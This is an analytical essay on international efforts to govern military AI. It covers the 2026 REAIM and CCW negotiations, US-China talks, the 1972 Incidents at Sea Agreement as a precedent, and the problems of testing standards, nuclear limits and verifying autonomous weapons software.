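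The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have lost support. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a general call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action", but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration, which covered human responsibility, risk assessments and testing. Neither the United States nor China signed. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments were in a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves while their adversaries move ahead. The change of government in Washington probably also explains part of the decline.

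The United Nations General Assembly has passed resolutions on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, all by large majorities. The United States voted for the first two but joined Russia in opposing the 2025 resolution. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, cites a resolution that 163 countries voted for on October 29, 2026, as evidence of broad support for international controls. General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, so voting for one does not oblige a state to test anything. In 2024, the Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of resolutions on military AI as a whole. These led to the UN talks in June 2026 for which Human Rights Watch wrote its briefing on targeting.

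### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is the only one of these processes that could soon produce binding rules. It has 128 member states and five protocols on particular kinds of weapon, such as blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

In September 2026 a CCW expert group met to finish a text on which states could base an agreement. On September 4, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that diplomats doubted the group would agree. The group did adopt a report, but only after the United States and Russia forced the removal of several safeguards, according to a Washington Post investigation summarized in *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026).

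A fuller summary from China's state news agency, Xinhua, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), lists three of the deleted requirements: that systems work predictably and reliably, that states consider ethics when they use AI weapons, and that people review AI-identified military targets before a strike. The changes came on the last day, in a closed meeting with the UN's cameras off. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits. The Post relied on three people familiar with the talks and documents it had seen.

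The loss of the words "predictable" and "reliable" probably mattered most for the risk of errors, because a state can't show that a weapon has either quality without testing it. 谭 adds that the Pentagon's 2023 directive contains provisions similar to several of the deleted ones. American diplomats were therefore resisting international rules that resembled US policy. They may have wanted to keep that policy easy to change, since the Pentagon was already revising the directive.

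The next step was a conference in November that would decide whether to negotiate a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days each in 2027 and 2028. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 supporters of a binding agreement. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes them more cautiously as states "supporting or open to negotiating" one.

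The conference ended early on Saturday, November 21. It gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". States will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument will be legally binding.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night of the talks. At about 2 a.m., the proposed text still directed states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold favors a treaty and blames both governments, but this account suggests that Russia was more stubborn than the United States at the end.

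The United States prefers voluntary norms, and The Science Diplomat reported that the country had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. Russia argues that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. Russia is right that the law forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, but the law does not specify how often a weapon may mistake a bus for a tank or how its makers should measure this. A new protocol could specify both.

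It can also be reasonable to move slowly, because early rules may not fit later weapons. CNAS points out that governments around 1900 correctly foresaw the dangers of aerial bombing and poison gas, but often wrote rules that didn't suit the forms these weapons later took. Similarly, a treaty written in 2016 might have covered humanoid robots at length and cheap drones only briefly.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The change is small. The expert group, which since 2023 had been tasked with formulating "elements" of an instrument, will now draft the instrument itself, but the same states can still block it.

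Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue one elsewhere, as governments did with antipersonnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties, and a treaty on autonomous weapons without them would not bind some of the forces most likely to use such weapons. It might still influence them. The United States mostly avoided using antipersonnel mines for decades without joining the ban, although in 2024 it agreed to supply some to Ukraine.

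### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have also discussed AI directly. Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, China said in its account of that meeting that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

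Trump said the leaders had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement, so the claim rests on Bessent's account.

If Bessent is right, the agreement is much broader than the one from November 2024, when President Biden and President Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put that earlier commitment in writing. But "involved" is a weak standard that even the hasty reviews reported for Lavender would meet.

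An incident channel could be useful sooner, because the United States and China could use it without agreeing on any limits on military AI. If an American drone fired near a Chinese ship by mistake, American officials could call within minutes to explain the error before China responded. But the channel only helps if someone answers, and in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A channel would be more dependable if both sides agreed in advance which incidents they must report and how quickly, and practiced using it.

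### The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea

The Cold War provides a good precedent for cooperation between rivals that don't trust each other. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other closely and sometimes steered at each other to force the other ship to turn away. In May 1967, the destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later, a Soviet bomber flew low past an American aircraft carrier and then crashed, killing the bomber's crew. Neither government wanted an incident like these to start a war.

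The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. Ships shadowing the other navy had to stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Each navy had to signal when its submarines were exercising nearby and give several days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft. Naval attachés passed on complaints, and officers from both navies met every year to review incidents.

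The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement "a quiet success" in 1985. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, large American and Soviet fleets shadowed each other in the Mediterranean without a major collision. Relations between the two countries were also improving in the early 1970s, so the agreement may not be the only reason they avoided one. It didn't stop deliberate confrontations. In 1988, Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in a dispute over the right to sail there.

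The agreement suited the problem unusually well. Both navies stood to lose ships in a collision, neither had to give up ships to comply, and a captain could see at once if the other side broke the rules. The annual meetings also let naval officers settle complaints without turning them into diplomatic disputes.

Later agreements of this kind have done less well. The United States and China signed one on military consultation at sea in 1998 and another on air and sea encounters in 2014, yet incidents have continued. This is probably partly because China objects to any American patrols near its coast, so some of the close encounters are intentional. Agreements between China and India about their disputed border did not prevent fighting in 2020. But soldiers on both sides generally obeyed an agreed rule against firearms, which CNAS thinks has probably reduced deaths.

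### Adapting the precedent to AI

In their 2021 report for CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre describe a range of confidence-building measures, which are actions states take to make an unintended war less likely, such as sharing information, giving notice or observing each other's forces. Horowitz and Scharre present these measures as ideas to examine and do not advocate any particular one.

The proposal closest to the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement is an "international autonomous incidents agreement", which would set rules for how autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles behave near another country's forces. States could tell each other where they plan to deploy such systems in disputed areas and set up a hotline for questions. One possible rule is that an autonomous system never fires first. If every country adopted this rule and every system obeyed it, autonomous systems would not start exchanging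 fire with each other.

A machine that is forbidden to fire first must still recognize when someone has fired at it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that an AI system patrolling a border could mistake warning shots for an attack and return fire. A rule against firing first therefore needs either a tested definition of an attack or a requirement that the machine retreat when it cannot tell whether it is under attack. The second option is easier, since losing an unmanned boat does much less harm than starting a war.

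States also abandon rules when obeying them would put their forces at too great a disadvantage. Before World War I, the law required warships to provide for the safety of a merchant ship's crew before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do so was easy to sink, and states abandoned the rule for unrestricted submarine warfare. They could likewise abandon a rule that autonomous drones must radio for permission to attack once an enemy jams the radio. Limits on behavior in peacetime and in crises are therefore more likely to last than limits on fighting in a major war.

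States could also mark autonomous systems with paint, lights or a radio signal, so that others know what they are dealing with. Fighter pilots already do something similar when they tip a wing to show the missiles underneath. Unlike a display of real missiles, though, a light that means "autonomous" can be false. Even a mark used in good faith may mislead if a drone switches between modes. CNAS warns that a signal that people trust but misunderstand could be at least as dangerous as no signal. Marks might work best for a simple fact that both sides want known, such as that nobody is on board.

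Another proposal is to keep autonomous systems out of certain areas, such as a demilitarized zone or an airliner route. Compliance is easy to observe. But a government may refuse to keep its machines out of disputed waters, where an accident is most likely to escalate, because agreeing could look like giving up its claim.

### Shared testing standards

An incidents agreement addresses what happens after military AI is fielded, while shared testing standards would address the haste to field it. CNAS suggests that defense ministers publicly stress the importance of testing, that governments publish how they test without revealing what a weapon can do, and that countries agree on common standards. Civilian scientists could also work together on AI safety, much as American and Soviet crews docked their spacecraft in orbit in 1975.

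These steps require few resources, but they might help an adversary build weapons that work better. Whether that is bad depends on how the weapons would otherwise fail. If the adversary's missiles miss their targets, the other side benefits, but everyone is worse off if its drones attack neutral ships or its warning system reports an attack that isn't happening. Governments could share methods for preventing the second kind of failure, such as ways to test a warning system for false alarms, while keeping methods for improving accuracy secret. The United States did something similar with nuclear weapons in 1962, when an official publicly described the locks that prevent their unauthorized use, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt them.

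Shared standards alone would do little to change the payoffs in the worked example, because a state can endorse a standard and then skip the tests. Standards could still help officials who already want to test, by giving them an international commitment to cite when a commander asks for a waiver.

### Limits near nuclear forces

Limits are easiest to justify for nuclear weapons, because a single error could kill millions. CNAS examines two possible agreements between nuclear states. One would require people to make every decision to launch. The other would ban nuclear weapons on bombers, submarines and other recoverable craft that have no crew. It would not cover missiles, because they have never had crews.

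A government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders might refuse an agreement because it wants a system that retaliates automatically if they are killed. The Soviet Union reportedly built a partly automated one, called Perimeter. Giving up such a system could be dangerous if it made leaders who feared being killed more inclined to fire first. Russian officers have also raised the idea of an uncrewed nuclear bomber.

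A state may want to keep software from launching missiles whatever its rivals do. An American president, for example, gains little by allowing it merely because Russia might. Verification therefore matters less for this kind of limit than for most others, and even an unverified promise can reassure other states. But such promises can achieve only a limited amount, because states will mostly agree to give up things they didn't want.

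### Whether anyone can check software

The main objection to binding limits on military AI is that software can't be inspected the way missiles can. An inspector can count silos, and a country needs years to build new ones. Two identical drones may differ only in whether their code waits for an operator's approval. A government could show inspectors the version that waits and install the other within hours. It would also be reluctant to show its code, because an enemy could use it to find weaknesses and design decoys.

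The worked example helps to show how much slow detection matters. Suppose two states agree to test before fielding each new system, and each will rush forever after it discovers that the other has cheated. Let *δ* be the chance, after each round, that the rivalry continues, and let *k* be the number of rounds a cheat can rush before its rival finds out. If an accident costs its owner 30, honesty pays 3.5 a round, undetected cheating pays 4, and mutual rushing pays −1. Keeping the agreement is better as long as

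3.5 ≥ 4(1 − *δ*ᵏ) − *δ*ᵏ, which means *δ*ᵏ ≥ 0.1.

If *δ* is 0.9, the agreement holds even if cheating takes 21 rounds to discover. If a state loses only 10 from an accident, the payoffs become 4.5, 8 and 3, and the condition becomes *δ*ᵏ ≥ 0.7, so cheating must be discovered within three rounds. Slow verification may therefore be good enough for systems whose failures badly hurt their owners, but not for those whose failures mostly hurt other people.

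States could agree on rules for how autonomous systems behave instead of rules for their code. CNAS notes that other countries can watch how an autonomous ship or aircraft acts even though they can't read its program. Such rules work well for keeping a safe distance or staying out of an area, but badly for rare faults, which may not appear in any encounter that other countries observe.

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states keep sealed records showing that a person authorized each attack. After an attack, a state would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If another country later questioned the attack, investigators could open the record and check it against the fingerprint, and the state would not have to make its software public. Such records would make it hard to invent a story afterward,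 but they would not prove that the person who approved the attack had checked the target. A government could also refuse to open them, much as the Pentagon has withheld its report on the Minab strike.

Inspectors could also check hardware. Training a frontier model takes a large data center, which satellites can see, so states might be able to monitor the biggest models this way. But no inspector could count all the cheap minicomputers that can run a drone like the one in Zaporizhzhia.

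States have kept some arms agreements that lacked inspections and broken others. The 1995 CCW protocol on blinding lasers has no inspection system, yet no army is known to have fielded a laser designed to blind people permanently. The Biological Weapons Convention also lacked inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it in 1972 but secretly built the largest germ weapons program in history. Armies probably gave up blinding lasers easily because they had better ways to disable an enemy. Autonomous drones are much more useful, so an unverified ban on them would be fragile. States would give up less under a requirement to test the drones, so they would have less reason to cheat.

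### Targeting software is mostly outside the talks

The Geneva talks cover only autonomous weapons. An officer approves each target in the Maven Smart System, so a CCW protocol could exclude Maven entirely, and it could exclude Lavender too. The deleted requirement for people to review targets identified by AI might have brought some of this software closer to being covered by the rules. Commanders approved the Minab strike, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not have prevented it.

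Broader agreements exist, but none of them binds anyone:

| Process | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration (2023) | All military AI | Voluntary |
| REAIM declaration (2026) | All military AI | Voluntary |
| General Assembly resolutions | Autonomous weapons, with a separate series on all military AI | Recommendations |
| CCW instrument (drafting in 2027 and 2028) | Autonomous weapons | Undecided |

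A ban on autonomous weapons can have little effect if it defines them too narrowly. According to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, one influential definition counts a weapon as autonomous only if it expands its abilities beyond human expectations without any human intervention. Hardly any system in use does that, so a state could accept a ban based on this definition without changing anything. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose covering any system that depends on modern machine learning and contributes to decisions about lethal force, including by giving advice. Their examples include Project Maven and Lavender.

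This definition fits the risks better, but it would be much harder to get governments to accept. It covers software that the United States already uses in every major operation, and other countries are even less able to observe this software than a drone because it runs on classified networks. An agreement on such software would probably have to start with modest steps, such as publishing test methods or keeping records of what the software recommended.

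Planning models have received even less attention. The promises about nuclear weapons cover who decides to launch, but not the advice that person receives from a model. Governments could agree to test these models for a tendency to recommend escalation and to share the results. They would have little to lose, since researchers have mostly tested commercial products that anyone can try.
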